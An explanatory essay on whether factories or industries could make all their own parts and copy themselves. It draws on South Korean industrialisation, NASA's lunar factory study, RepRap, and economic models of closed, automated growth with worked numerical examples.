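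South Korean and Taiwanese workshops were making simple lathes and drilling machines by the 1960s. In the second half of the 1970s, larger firms began making numerically controlled machines, which follow programmed instructions instead of needing an operator to guide each cut. But they generally imported the controllers, especially from the Japanese firm Fanuc, and many of their precision bearings and high-speed spindles came from Japan or Europe. Taiwan later developed its own suppliers of spindles and of the ball screws that move a machine's parts into position. Controllers were harder to replace because customers trusted the established brands and their operators already knew how to use them.

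A lathe built this way has high closure by weight, since most of its weight is in the cast-iron bed and other large parts that local foundries can make. Its closure by value is lower, because the controller, motors and precision bearings weigh little but cost a lot.

Hyundai had similar difficulties when it began building ships. According to Rodrik, it bought its first design from a Scottish firm whose yard could build only half a ship at a time. Hyundai also built its ship in two halves, and they did not quite fit together. Japanese firms would sell it engines, but apparently at a higher price than Japanese shipyards paid. Hyundai eventually designed its own ships and built its own engines, which was worthwhile only because it was building so many ships.

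Like the works at Ranchi, Hyundai's shipyard needed the government's help to find customers. When foreign buyers cancelled orders in the shipping slump of 1975, President Park Chung Hee made South Korean refineries carry their oil in Korean-owned tankers. But Hyundai later sold ships all over the world, while Ranchi continued to depend on Indian steelworks.

South Korea also went ahead with a state steelworks, POSCO, after the World Bank refused to lend money for it in the early 1970s, arguing that the country had no comparative advantage in steel. The Bank later called POSCO arguably the most efficient steel producer in the world. Between 1977 and 1984 the local content of its output rose from 44 to 75 percent, as South Korean firms began supplying equipment and spare parts.

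The economist Ian Little estimated that the annual return on investment in South Korea fell from 31 percent in 1963–73 to 18 percent in 1974–79, and he blamed the government's broader push into heavy industry and chemicals. Oil prices also rose sharply in those years, so his figures do not show how much of the fall the push caused. They are still a reason not to assume that every factory that replaced imports was a success.

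A country may benefit from making some machines even if foreign ones are cheaper. *Capital Goods Imports and Economic Growth* (2007) argues that a well-developed local capital-goods industry helps a country use imported machines more efficiently. For example, engineers who build lathes can repair and adapt foreign ones. A country does not need to make every kind of machine to get this benefit.

### Japan's controls on chip materials in 2019

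South Korea still depended on Japan for some inputs after becoming one of the world's largest chip producers. In July 2019 Japan began requiring separate export licences for three materials that South Korean firms used to make chips and displays. These were photoresist (a light-sensitive coating used to print circuit patterns), hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans silicon) and fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible displays). Japan supplied more than 90% of South Korea's imported photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, and a little under half of its imported hydrogen fluoride.

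These materials were a tiny part of the industry's inputs by value. South Korean firms spent a few hundred million dollars a year on them, while the country's chip exports were worth more than $120 billion in 2018. But a factory cannot print circuits without photoresist.

The controls did not stop the factories. Japan approved some shipments within weeks, and South Korean firms found other suppliers of hydrogen fluoride, including domestic ones. Advanced photoresist was harder to replace, and some of the replacement supply came from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after relations between the two governments improved. Japan had never cut off supplies entirely, so nobody found out how long the factories could have run without them. South Korea responded to the controls by finding more suppliers and making more of the materials itself.

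### Fast growth in a much larger world economy

South Korea's income per person grew by 6.8 percent a year between 1960 and 1989, and Taiwan's by 6.2 percent, fast enough to double in ten to twelve years. Neither country came close to making all its own machines during that period, which is strong evidence that fast growth does not require a closed economy. Japan, which made far more of its own equipment, still imported the oil and iron ore that its industries needed.

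South Korea and Taiwan could grow this way because their suppliers and customers were much larger. Being small also kept investment profitable. In a closed economy, each additional loom eventually makes cloth less valuable, because the same people have to buy it all. Gene Grossman, another economist who commented on Rodrik's paper, cited a model in which a small country avoids this by moving into industries that use more capital and selling their products abroad. As long as the country remains small, it can accumulate capital quickly for a long time without lowering the return.

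How long that takes depends on how much faster the country grows than its markets. Suppose an exporter starts with 1 percent of a world market that grows by 5 percent a year, and its sales grow by 20 percent a year. It will have a tenth of the market after about 17 years. After 35 years, it would have to sell more than the whole market buys. South Korea's shipbuilders reached a quarter of their market, but across the economy as a whole, most of the world's buyers and machine builders were still outside the country.

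## How close has any design come to making all its own parts?

Nobody has built a machine, or a group of machines, that makes all its own parts. Since about 1980 engineers have designed factories that would do so, mostly for the Moon, where anything imported from Earth is very expensive. The hardware built so far either makes some of its own parts, which people then assemble, or assembles parts that other factories made.

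### Closure by weight, parts, value, energy and control

Designers of lunar factories usually quote closure by weight, because weight determines how much a rocket has to carry. The same machine can have a very different closure figure by number of parts or by value. The table below describes a hypothetical robot that weighs 100 kg and costs $20,000.

| Component | Weight (kg) | Number of parts | Value |
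|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, arms and covers | 80 | 60 | $3,000 |
| Screws and other fasteners | 2 | 400 | $100 |
| Motors and wiring | 14 | 20 | $3,900 |
| Bearings, chips and sensors | 4 | 20 | $13,000 |

Suppose a factory makes every part of a robot except the bearings, chips and sensors. Its closure is 96 percent by weight and by number of parts, but only 35 percent by value. If it also buys its screws, closure by number of parts drops to 16 percent, while the other two figures hardly change. In both cases the factory cannot produce a working robot by itself, because a robot without chips cannot move.

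High closure by weight is still useful on the Moon, where making 96 percent of the parts by weight cuts the cargo to a twenty-fifth. On Earth, where freight is cheap, closure by value is a better measure of what an industry must pay its suppliers.

A factory also needs energy and instructions. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, therefore distinguish three kinds of closure. A factory has matter closure if it can make all its materials and parts, energy closure if it can power itself, and information closure if it can control itself. A factory that people operate by remote control could make all its parts and still have little information closure.

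A factory that makes all its own parts has to make every kind it needs, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A workshop with one lathe might be able to make every shaft in a steelworks but take twenty years to do it.

### NASA's lunar factory

Freitas and Gilbreath's report describes a lunar factory that a team designed at a ten-week NASA summer study in 1980. The factory would start as a 100-tonne seed, take a year to unpack and then make 100 tonnes of its own components every year. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into pure materials, and other machines would cast parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells.

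The team chose a mass of 100 tonnes and a copying time of one year before working out the design in detail. A hundred tonnes was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and NASA's former administrator had mentioned the figure in public. It also lay between estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-copying lunar factories and 433 tonnes for a self-copying interstellar probe. The team chose one year for similar reasons. They then estimated the mass of each part of a factory with that output, and the total came to between 63 and 146 tonnes.

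The estimate is consistent with the original choice but is only weak evidence for it. The lower total allows only 137 kg for all the machines that turn materials into parts, so it cannot include the 7-tonne plant for making electronics mentioned in *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study. The team called its figures crude and the design a proof of principle.

The report also mentions closure of 90 to 96 percent, but those figures come from earlier studies of space factories that made other products. In one such design, described by the National Space Society, a factory makes about 100,000 tonnes of components a year for solar power satellites. It imports 4,400 tonnes from Earth, and assembling the satellites requires another 3,400 tonnes of imports. Roughly 90 percent of a finished satellite would come from the Moon, but this does not show whether the factory could make its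 own furnaces and machine tools.

For its own factory the team aimed at 100 percent closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information. It got furthest with chemical elements. For each element, the team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to make one kilogram of itself:

R = O ÷ (E × I)

O is the element's share of the factory's weight, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed to be 93 percent.

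Soil from the Moon's dark plains contains about 6.8 percent aluminium but only 14 parts per million of copper. Suppose a factory is 20 percent aluminium and 1 percent copper. Each kilogram of factory requires about 3.2 kg of soil for the aluminium and about 750 kg for the copper. If the factory processes only 3.2 kg of soil per kilogram of its mass, and its other elements are as easy to get as aluminium, it gets 99 percent of its materials but almost no copper.

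The team dealt with this by designing the factory to avoid rare elements. It uses 18 elements and needs 45 kg of soil per kilogram of output, or 4,500 tonnes of soil a year. With the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, it would have needed nearly 3,000 kg of soil per kilogram. Both versions reach 90 percent closure with 14 kg of soil or less per kilogram, so the report suggests it may be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 percent.

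The case for making every part is much weaker. The team had no parts list, and thought compiling and checking one would take tens of thousands of working hours. Assuming that the average part weighs 0.1 kg, it estimated that the factory would have a million parts, perhaps of a thousand different kinds. It argued that four processes (casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, drawing fibres and cutting with lasers) could make most of the bolts, shafts, springs and pipes in ordinary machines. This makes complete closure plausible for simple parts, but nobody checked whether the factory could make each of its own parts.

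### What existing industry proves

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no reason in principle why a machine system could not reach full closure. They repeat the argument that the factories in the United States, taken together, can clearly make more factories. The whole world is a better example, because the United States imports machines. But even if the argument is sound, it does not show how small a self-copying industry could be. The NASA team had already described the minimum size as unknown.

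Henry Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit took in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and produced finished cars. It made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines, and so achieved nearly 100 percent closure for cars. But to copy itself, the works would also have had to make its own equipment, such as rolling mills and stamping presses.

Freitas and Merkle expected molecular machines to make closure easier. They describe a proposed robot arm, which nobody has built, with about 4 million atoms and 50 parts. It would weigh only about 50 times as much as an average part, whereas a machine that makes chips can weigh tens of thousands of times as much as its product.

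### RepRap and its "vitamins"

In 2005, designers in Britain began work on RepRap, a 3D printer meant to print as many of its own parts as possible. Many people have used one RepRap to make parts for another. According to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), the first version could print half of its plastic parts but none of its metal parts or electronics.

RepRap builders call the parts they have to buy "vitamins", a term the NASA report also used. Just as the human body cannot make vitamin C and must get it from food, a RepRap must get its motors, metal rods and circuit boards from outside. It also needs plastic filament, electricity and somebody to assemble the new printer.

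*Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a set of nineteen small machines, most of them made of about 120 blocks each, that would sort the blocks they receive, copy a set of instructions and build more machines like themselves. They would do all of their own assembly but make none of the blocks. The paper is meant to show that the problem is tractable, not to demonstrate working machines.

### Importing less with each generation

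The NASA factory has to arrive on the Moon with everything it needs to copy itself. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with a smaller set of machines that cannot copy itself. This first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people control from Earth. It makes a second set from poor alloys, and that set is 2.5 times as heavy and less efficient. Later generations make better materials and import less.

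| Generation | Target share of electronics made on the Moon | Source of electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Complete machines come from Earth |
| 2 | none at first | Electronics boxes come from Earth, and later machines make a few crude components |
| 3 | 90% | The Moon makes circuit boards, and chips come from Earth |
| 4 | 95% | The Moon builds its first chip-making equipment |
| 5 | 99% | The Moon makes its own chips |
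| 6 | 100% | The Moon makes everything |

In one version of the plan, lunar industry grows to 156 tonnes with a total of 12 tonnes launched from Earth. In a faster version, it grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes with 41 tonnes launched.

Electronics make up about 390 kg of the first set, or 5 percent of its weight, not counting any in its power station. An industry that made everything else would therefore have 95 percent closure by weight, but it could not run any robots without imported electronics. Metzger and colleagues also calculate that if the lunar industry never made its own chips, the weight of its imports would grow exponentially along with the industry.

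Metzger and colleagues' model is a spreadsheet that tracks mass, energy and production time. They entered the percentages in the table as targets, so the model shows how much Earth would have to launch if the Moon met them, but not whether machines could do so. It also assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, whereas commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) recalculates the output of the first set and gets 24.5 tonnes a year at the assumed speed, but only 4.9 tonnes at 0.1 kg an hour. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that slow printers could stretch each generation to ten years. They suggest printing moulds and casting the parts instead, which they think could raise the speed to 1 kg an hour.

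### Motors and vacuum tubes

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has concentrated on the parts that the other designs would import. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, Ellery (2020) describes 3D printing electric motors from basic materials as the key to a self-copying machine. Drills, excavators, lathes and printers all need motors and something to control them. In *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon*, he assumes that the frames of these machines will be relatively trivial to make.

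In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery says a self-copying factory needs close to 100 percent closure of matter, energy and information, and must make all its own parts and the tools to produce them. To reduce the number of designs the factory has to store, he suggests giving components more than one job. For example, a motor can also store energy as a flywheel.

Ellery thinks making solid-state electronics on the Moon would be virtually impossible, so he proposes vacuum tubes. These need only nickel, tungsten, glass and Kovar, a metal alloy, according to *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, a Space.com article. But tubes are bulky. ENIAC, the American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 of them and weighed around 30 tons, almost a third as much as NASA's seed. Ellery hopes to save space with a neural network, which he expects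 to be smaller and easier to print than an ordinary computer. If the network cannot run the factory, people or computers elsewhere will have to, and the design will have increased its matter closure by reducing its information closure.

The materials may also be a problem. Lunar soil contains about 0.36 parts per million of tungsten, according to NASA's figures, so a kilogram of tungsten would take about 3,000 tonnes of soil. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) adds material from asteroids to the lunar design to achieve full closure.

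The hardware is much more modest than the design. The Space.com article shows a small motor with some 3D-printed parts and reports that Ellery's team had used a trial neural network to control a small rover. Neither can copy itself, though with a fully printed motor, RepRap builders would no longer have to buy one of the main items they need.

### Factories where robots help build robots

In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a factory near Lake Yamanaka in which industrial robots would make other robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that Fanuc expected to make robots and other equipment worth about $70 million in the first year with 100 supervisory staff. Within five years it hoped to make $300 million worth with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary machine factory would need for the same output.

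Fanuc still uses robots to build robots. The robots load metal into machine tools, move parts between machines and do much of the assembly, while people design the products, maintain the equipment and deal with problems. Fanuc makes its own motors and controllers but buys chips and many of the precision gears in its robots' joints.

Makers of humanoid robots have similar ambitions. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory to build up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and planned to have its robots carry materials and help with assembly alongside human workers. It intended to build joints, hands and batteries itself, buying some of their parts from suppliers. Another American company, Apptronik, agreed in 2025 to test its robots in the factories of Jabil, the manufacturer that would build them. The robots would begin with jobs such as sorting parts and delivering them to the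 production line. These plans do not show how much of the work robots went on to do.

Fully automating assembly would still automate only a small part of what an industry must do to copy itself. In NASA's design, the assembly robots make up less than 1 percent of the seed's mass. Including the warehouse, transport vehicles and mobile repair robots raises that to 5 to 10 percent. The chemical processing equipment alone weighs 15 to 76 tonnes.

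The NASA report gives the extreme example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. It could be said to reproduce, but somebody else would have done nearly all the work. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) makes the same point about robots that snap together ready-made modules. These robots have a low "degree of self replication" because large factories have already made the motors, sensors and processors inside the modules. A bacterium has a high degree because it builds itself from simple molecules.

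For this reason, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note about automated industry, predicts that a whole set of factories will copy itself, rather than individual robots doing so. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The first robots could still be very useful. On the Moon, according to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, they could put up solar arrays, tanks and imported reactors well before they could make the working components.

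### Why the last few percent are hardest

The NASA report lists microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments among the parts that a space factory might import. These parts weigh little, but making each kind requires equipment that the rest of the factory doesn't need.

Precision is one obstacle to making every part. The NASA team expected plaster casting to make small parts accurate to about 0.1 mm, which is good enough for a bracket, but the balls in a precision bearing have to be round to within a thousandth of a millimetre or less. A factory can reach that precision, since people have long used less accurate machines to make more accurate ones by grinding and measuring repeatedly. But it then needs grinding machines and measuring instruments, which contain precise parts of their own.

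Some plants also cannot shrink to match a small factory's needs. NASA's seed has two plants that extract materials from soil with acid. Each weighs 1.25 tonnes, and the smallest workable version weighs about 1 tonne. If the team had scaled the seed down in proportion, these plants would have reached their minimum size when the seed weighed 80 tonnes, and any smaller seed would have needed a new design. Other plants would work at a smaller size but would be uneconomic. Soviet engineers gave India this warning about heavy machinery.

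Making every part is harder to justify when some are needed only in small quantities. Suppose a 100-tonne factory needs 40 kg of special parts to copy itself, and the smallest plant that can make them weighs 10 tonnes. Adding the plant raises closure by 0.04 percentage points but makes the factory 10 percent heavier. At the same output, the factory will take 10 percent longer to copy itself, and the new plant will stand idle most of the time.

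The new plant also has parts, some of which the factory may not be able to make. The NASA report works out when this process ends. If making each kind of part requires, on average, one or more new kinds of part, the list grows forever. If the average is below one, the list is finite but can still be long. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 2,000 if the average is 0.5, and 10,000 if it is 0.9.

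Ordinary parts keep the average low because a lathe that makes one shaft can make thousands of others, including the lathe's own, but chips raise it because the equipment that makes them contains many parts that nothing else in the factory uses. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer Friedman, who said chips top everyone's list of vitamin parts because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment.

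## Must a self-replicating industry close the whole loop?

An industry can copy itself without making everything that people buy. It needs only the goods that copying requires, and it can buy some of those from outsiders for as long as they can supply enough. In the main example below, purchases worth 4 percent of each new machine make no difference for six years and then end the industry's exponential growth.

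### Which goods belong in the loop

In *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960), the economist Piero Sraffa distinguished basic from non-basic products, a distinction that helps define the "whole" loop. Basic products are used, directly or indirectly, to produce everything, while non-basic products are used to produce only some things or nothing at all (Roncaglia 2009, *Basic and Non-Basic Products*).

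In the invented input–output table, steel and machines are basic because steelmakers use machines, machine builders use steel, and farms use both. Food is non-basic because only farms use it as an input. Anything that goes into a basic product also goes indirectly into everything else, so it is basic too. The basic products can therefore reproduce themselves without the non-basic ones.

This leaves out the workers' food. If the table counted it as an input to steel, food would become a basic good. Sraffa treated wages as a share of the surplus, so food isn't basic in his system, but Vakil and Brahmananda had good reason to count it when they wrote about India. If robots did all the work, the loop would need electricity and spare parts for them instead of food.

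According to *Basics, Non-Basics and Joint Production* (Steedman, 1980), Sraffa held that the way an economy makes its basic products helps determine prices and the rate of profit, while the way it makes non-basic ones does not. The same is true of the maximum growth rate, which in such a model equals the maximum rate of profit. If steel became harder to make, the whole industry would copy itself more slowly, whereas a similar problem with shirts would only reduce the number of shirts.

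Some non-basic goods could not grow as fast as the rest of the economy. *Listen to Sraffa's silences* (Sinha, 2012) discusses Sraffa's example of "beans", a crop that uses up a large part of its own harvest as seed. If sowing 100 kg of beans yields only 110 kg, the crop can grow by at most 10 percent per harvest, however fast machines multiply. Beans might become scarce and expensive, but that would not slow the production of machines.

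The loop differs from a modern economy in its mix of industries. According to Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), construction, machinery, primary metals, fabricated metals, motor vehicles and electronics now account for about a tenth of American output, but would account for more than three fifths in the mix that would grow fastest.

Even that calculation probably includes some things that copying does not require, because an input–output table records what firms buy, whether or not their machines need it. For example, Binder based the inputs of an AI data centre on what existing data-hosting firms buy, which includes advertising.

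### A graph or a pipeline?

*The economy is a graph, not a pipeline* (January 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument without Sraffa's vocabulary. It responds to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) and to the general claim that automating a share X of the economy can multiply output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − X). By this rule, automating 90 percent of the economy could raise output at most tenfold, because the remaining 10 percent would limit total output.

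The rule assumes that all industries have to grow together. The post's author, a manufacturing engineer, replies that a group of industries can grow alone if it needs little from other industries. Automated mines and factories could multiply without more doctors or housing in San Francisco. They would still need to buy a few things, such as semiconductors and rare earths, and these purchases could limit their growth.

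One reader objected that such a group would be very hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Almost everything depends on steel, concrete, copper wire and similar basic goods, usually within three steps. The group would have to make nearly all of these about as cheaply as everyone else does, so it would need to be at least as big as the economy of a large country. At that size it would contain most industries, and the rule would apply inside it.

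The author agreed that the group would be very big, but expected it to be much smaller than today's manufacturing, which mostly makes consumer goods. It would include many products such as machine tools, wire, sheet metal and electric motors, but could put off making semiconductors. The author accepted that the 1 ÷ (1 − X) limit would hold until the industries began to supply each other. Another reader asked how small a fully closed loop could be starting from today's technology, and nobody in the discussion had an estimate.

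The objection is about how big the loop must be, and it does not show that the loop must include hospitals or shops. It does mean that a single factory town could not operate independently of the world economy, because it would need a country's worth of heavy industry.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, give a more formal version of the bottleneck argument. They model an economy as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. The tasks that improve slowly are "weak links", and they restrain growth even when machines do the other tasks extremely well. How much this matters for copying depends on where the weak links are. If only people can cut hair, haircuts will take up a growing share of consumer spending and total output as economists measure it will grow more slowly, but the machines can still multiply. If only people can repair chip-making equipment,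 the weak link is inside the loop and slows everything, including copying.

### When the industry outgrows its suppliers

Let K be the value of the industry's capital, g its growth rate, and m its outside share, the part of each new unit of capital, by value, that must come from outside. The industry adds gK of capital a year, so it has to buy mgK from outsiders. If they can supply at most S a year, the industry reaches the limit when mgK = S. Starting from K₀, this takes:

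t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(S ÷ (mgK₀))

Suppose an industry starts with $10 billion of capital and grows at a continuous rate of 1 a year, doubling every 8.3 months. (This rate is rounded, and is a little faster than the yearly doubling that Binder estimates.) Outsiders can supply $200 billion a year, the outside share is 4 percent, and nothing wears out. The industry reaches the limit of outside supply when it has $5 trillion of capital, after 6.2 years and nine doublings.

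From then on the industry can add only S ÷ m, or $5 trillion, each year, so its growth becomes linear instead of exponential. Its next doubling takes one year, the one after that two, and the one after that four. The industry is in the position of Raj and Sen's country with fixed export earnings, except that it is short of the goods themselves, not the money to buy them.

The LessWrong rule applies here in a different form. An industry that makes 96 percent of its capital can add 25 times as much capital a year as it buys from outside, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.96) = 25. The rule limits growth only once the industry is buying everything its suppliers can sell.

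Cutting the outside share m tenfold, to 0.4 percent, raises the limit from $5 trillion to $50 trillion, but the industry reaches the higher limit only 2.3 years later than it would have reached the lower one. Each halving of m, or doubling of S, delays the limit by one doubling time.

If S grows more slowly than the industry, the industry's growth rate eventually falls to S's growth rate. If S grows by 3 percent a year, the limit takes effect after 6.4 years. A decade later, the industry is still growing by about 11 percent a year, but its growth rate keeps falling towards 3 percent.

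Wear makes the limit stricter, because replacements need outside parts too. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year and S is constant, growth stops at $50 trillion, when replacing worn-out capital takes every outside part the industry can buy.

Outside goods also cannot replace one another, which a single figure for S does not reflect. Suppose the industry needs a light-sensitive coating that makes up 0.01 percent of the value of new capital, and the world can supply $200 million of it a year. Exponential growth then stops when the industry is building $2 trillion of new capital a year, almost a year before it would have run short of outside goods in general. The input that is scarcest relative to the industry's need limits growth, and it may be one of the cheapest.

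The outside share may be higher than 4 percent. The robot in the previous section's example had 96 percent closure by weight, but its bought-in parts made up 65 percent of its value. An industry with a 65 percent outside share would reach the limit at about $310 billion, after only 3.4 years.

Human labour is also an outside input. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* points out that complex capital goods take a lot of skilled labour to make, much of it further back in the supply chain. An industry that made every part of its machines but still needed people to design and adjust them would have a larger outside share than its purchases of parts suggest.

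### What it costs to make the last 4 percent

The industry could avoid the limit by making the outside goods itself, but this would probably take more capital than making the goods it would otherwise sell in exchange for them. If it takes ten times as much, the industry needs 0.96 + 0.04 × 10, or 1.36, times as much capital per unit of output. Its growth rate then falls from 1 to 0.74 a year, and its doubling time rises from 8.3 to 11.3 months.

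If making the outside goods takes c times the usual capital, the doubling time is multiplied by 1 + m(c − 1). The increase is modest when m is 4 percent, but when m is 65 percent the doubling time rises from 8.3 months to nearly five years.

The table shows the industry's capital in trillions of dollars under three policies. In the last column, the industry buys everything it can and starts making the rest only when outside suppliers can no longer meet its demand.

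| Year | Always buys the 4 percent | Makes everything from the start | Buys first, then makes what it cannot buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 13.9 | 3.6 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 23.9 | 15.6 | 108 |
| 12 | 33.9 | 67.9 | 477 |

The industry that makes everything is smaller than the one that always buys until about year 11, when it overtakes it. Both are then at around $28 trillion, not far below the $34 trillion that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives for all American business capital and the public infrastructure that business uses. Making everything from the start would therefore be a mistake if the industry were expected to stop growing before it reached that size.

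Buying first and making later is much better than either. By year 10 it gives almost seven times as much capital as making everything from the start, because the industry grows at the faster rate early on. Shortages of ore or energy would probably keep any real industry from reaching the largest figures in the table. Metzger and colleagues propose a similar plan for the Moon, in which each generation of machines relies less on imports than the last.

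If the new plants take two years to build, the industry has to start on them in year 4, before any shortage makes the need for them obvious. At that point it is buying less than a seventh of what outsiders can supply. If it waited for the shortage, it would grow linearly for two years while the plants were being built.

The tenfold cost is only an assumption, but Binder's data show how much its effect on growth depends on the input. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the depletion of good mineral deposits by multiplying the capital that mining needs and recalculating the fastest possible growth. The same calculation applies to an industry that has to make an input inefficiently because it cannot buy it. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need ten times as much capital, the doubling time rises from 10.6 months to only 10.8, whereas the same increase for oil and gas fields raises it to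 20 months.

The series also considers robots that cost ten times as much and work that takes ten times as much computing. Together these raise the doubling time from 10.6 to 18 months, which roughly indicates how much more slowly an industry would grow with much worse robots and chips.

Moving an input outside the loop also has limited benefits. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then become the limit.

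### Stockpiles, substitutes and redesign

In its early years the example industry uses only a small part of the $200 billion of goods that outsiders could supply. If somebody bought and stored the rest, the stockpile would be worth just over $1 trillion by year 6.2, and exponential growth could continue until year 8.3. But an industry with $10 billion of capital could not pay for this, so outside investors would have to. When the stockpile ran out, growth would drop at once from a continuous rate of 1 a year to 0.12.

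Stockpiles are more useful for cheap inputs. Growing from $2 trillion to $5 trillion takes the industry eleven months and requires $300 million of the light-sensitive coating. Suppliers can make about $180 million of it in that time, so a stockpile worth $120 million would cover the rest if the coating did not spoil first.

A substitute can remove an input from the loop, because a product is basic only while production methods stay the same. Copper is in almost every electrical machine, but aluminium can often replace it. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current as a copper one, and weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. If motors and wiring are a fifth of a machine's cost, and their cost rises in proportion to their size, the machine costs 6 percent more and the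 doubling time goes from 8.3 to 8.8 months.

Other substitutes are much worse. The strongest permanent magnets contain rare-earth metals, and those used at high temperatures also need dysprosium. Ferrite magnets need neither, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size. The industry could mine its own dysprosium, but it would have to process 50 to 100 times as much rare-earth material and store or discard most of it.

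Redesign can also remove the need for human hands. In the discussion of *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a reader mentioned that Tesla's robots had trouble with cloth and other floppy materials. The post's author agreed that these are hard to automate and suggested avoiding them. Robots can stack and bolt rigid conductors in place of flexible wiring, which people have to install. Refrigerator makers avoid handling sheets of foam by producing the foam inside the cavity it has to fill. The author thinks AI could do much of this redesign once it can design machinery well, but said that current language models could not design anything mechanical.

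These methods work best together. A stockpile gives the industry time to test a substitute, and a redesign that halves the need for an input makes the stockpile last twice as long. Even combined, the methods leave the industry dependent on outsiders for anything it cannot store, replace or design out.

### Paying the outside suppliers

At first the example industry pays for its outside goods with 4 percent of its output. It can pay in machines, or in shirts or cars if its suppliers want those. Non-basic goods can therefore help an industry copy itself, just as South Korea used cloth to buy machinery.

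Selling machines to the suppliers can also raise S. If bearing makers are short of grinding machines and can buy them cheaply from the industry, they can supply more bearings. If S grew as fast as the industry, the limit would never bind, and the suppliers would in effect be part of the loop. Selling them machines will not help if they are short of something the industry cannot sell them, such as experienced engineers or permission to build.

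Once the limit binds, suppliers can charge much more. At the old prices, an extra dollar of outside goods lets the industry add $25 of capital. The industry would pay up to ten times the old price but no more, because it could instead make the goods itself with ten times the usual capital. At ten times the old price, buying would slow its growth as much as making everything itself. High prices would encourage outsiders to expand.

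Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued about who would want all this output. One asked who would buy a car every other day. Another compared the industry to automated factories on an alien planet, which can keep multiplying whether or not the inhabitants want their products. If the inhabitants own resources that the factories need, the factories could trade for those resources or take them by deception or force. The formula assumes that trade continues and that owners reinvest everything. If owners sold half the industry's output to consumers and reinvested the rest, the growth rate would halve, and the limit would start to constrain growth after about 14 years instead of 6.

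## How fast could a closed, automated industry double?

The continuous growth rate of 1 a year in the previous section's example was only an assumption. Binder has tried to calculate the rate from American production data. He estimates that industry could double roughly every year if machines did all the work with today's methods and made everything they needed, and every four to eight months if it also changed its methods. The first doubling would take several years because today's economy has too little machine-building capacity. All these figures assume that the industry already makes its own inputs, so they aren't evidence that it could do so.

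### A two-industry example

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces beyond its running needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

Suppose an economy has only steelworks and machine builders, and robots do all the work. For every $1 of steel they make in a year, steelworks need $2 of machines and use up 20 cents of steel. For every $1 of machines they make in a year, machine builders need $1 of machines and use up 40 cents of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

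The economy starts with $100 million of machines, split equally between the steelworks and the machine builders. Each year, the steelworks make $25 million of steel, keep $5 million for their own use and sell the other $20 million to the machine builders, who need exactly that much to make $50 million of machines. Of these, $10 million replace worn-out machines and $40 million enlarge the stock. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 0.4 a year and doubles in about 1.7 years.

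Any other split is slower. If the machine builders have $60 million of the machines, they run short of steel and make only $40 million of new ones. If they have $40 million, they again make $40 million, and steel piles up unused. The rate is 0.3 in both cases.

Growth also slows if some machines make goods that aren't used to make machines. Suppose farms use $20 million of the machines to grow food for people. The other $80 million can make $40 million of new machines, of which $30 million is left after replacing what wears out, so the growth rate falls to 0.3. If farms use $80 million, the rest can only replace what wears out, and growth stops. Feldman's model has the same trade-off.

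### The equation for many industries

For any number of industries, the condition for steady growth is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs and g is the growth rate. Ax is what the industries use up as they run, such as steel and electricity. Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow. A, D and B are tables in which each column lists what one industry needs per unit of output, as in the input–output table in the first section.

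In the example, with s for steel and m for machines, the equation becomes two lines:

s = 0.2s + 0.4m

m = 0.1(2s + m) + g(2s + m)

The first line gives s = 0.5m. Putting this into the second gives m = 0.2m + 2gm, so g is 0.4.

With hundreds of industries, a computer has to find g and the mix of outputs together. Only one mix lets every industry grow at the same rate with no negative outputs. An economy that starts with a different mix moves towards this one if it keeps investing for fast growth.

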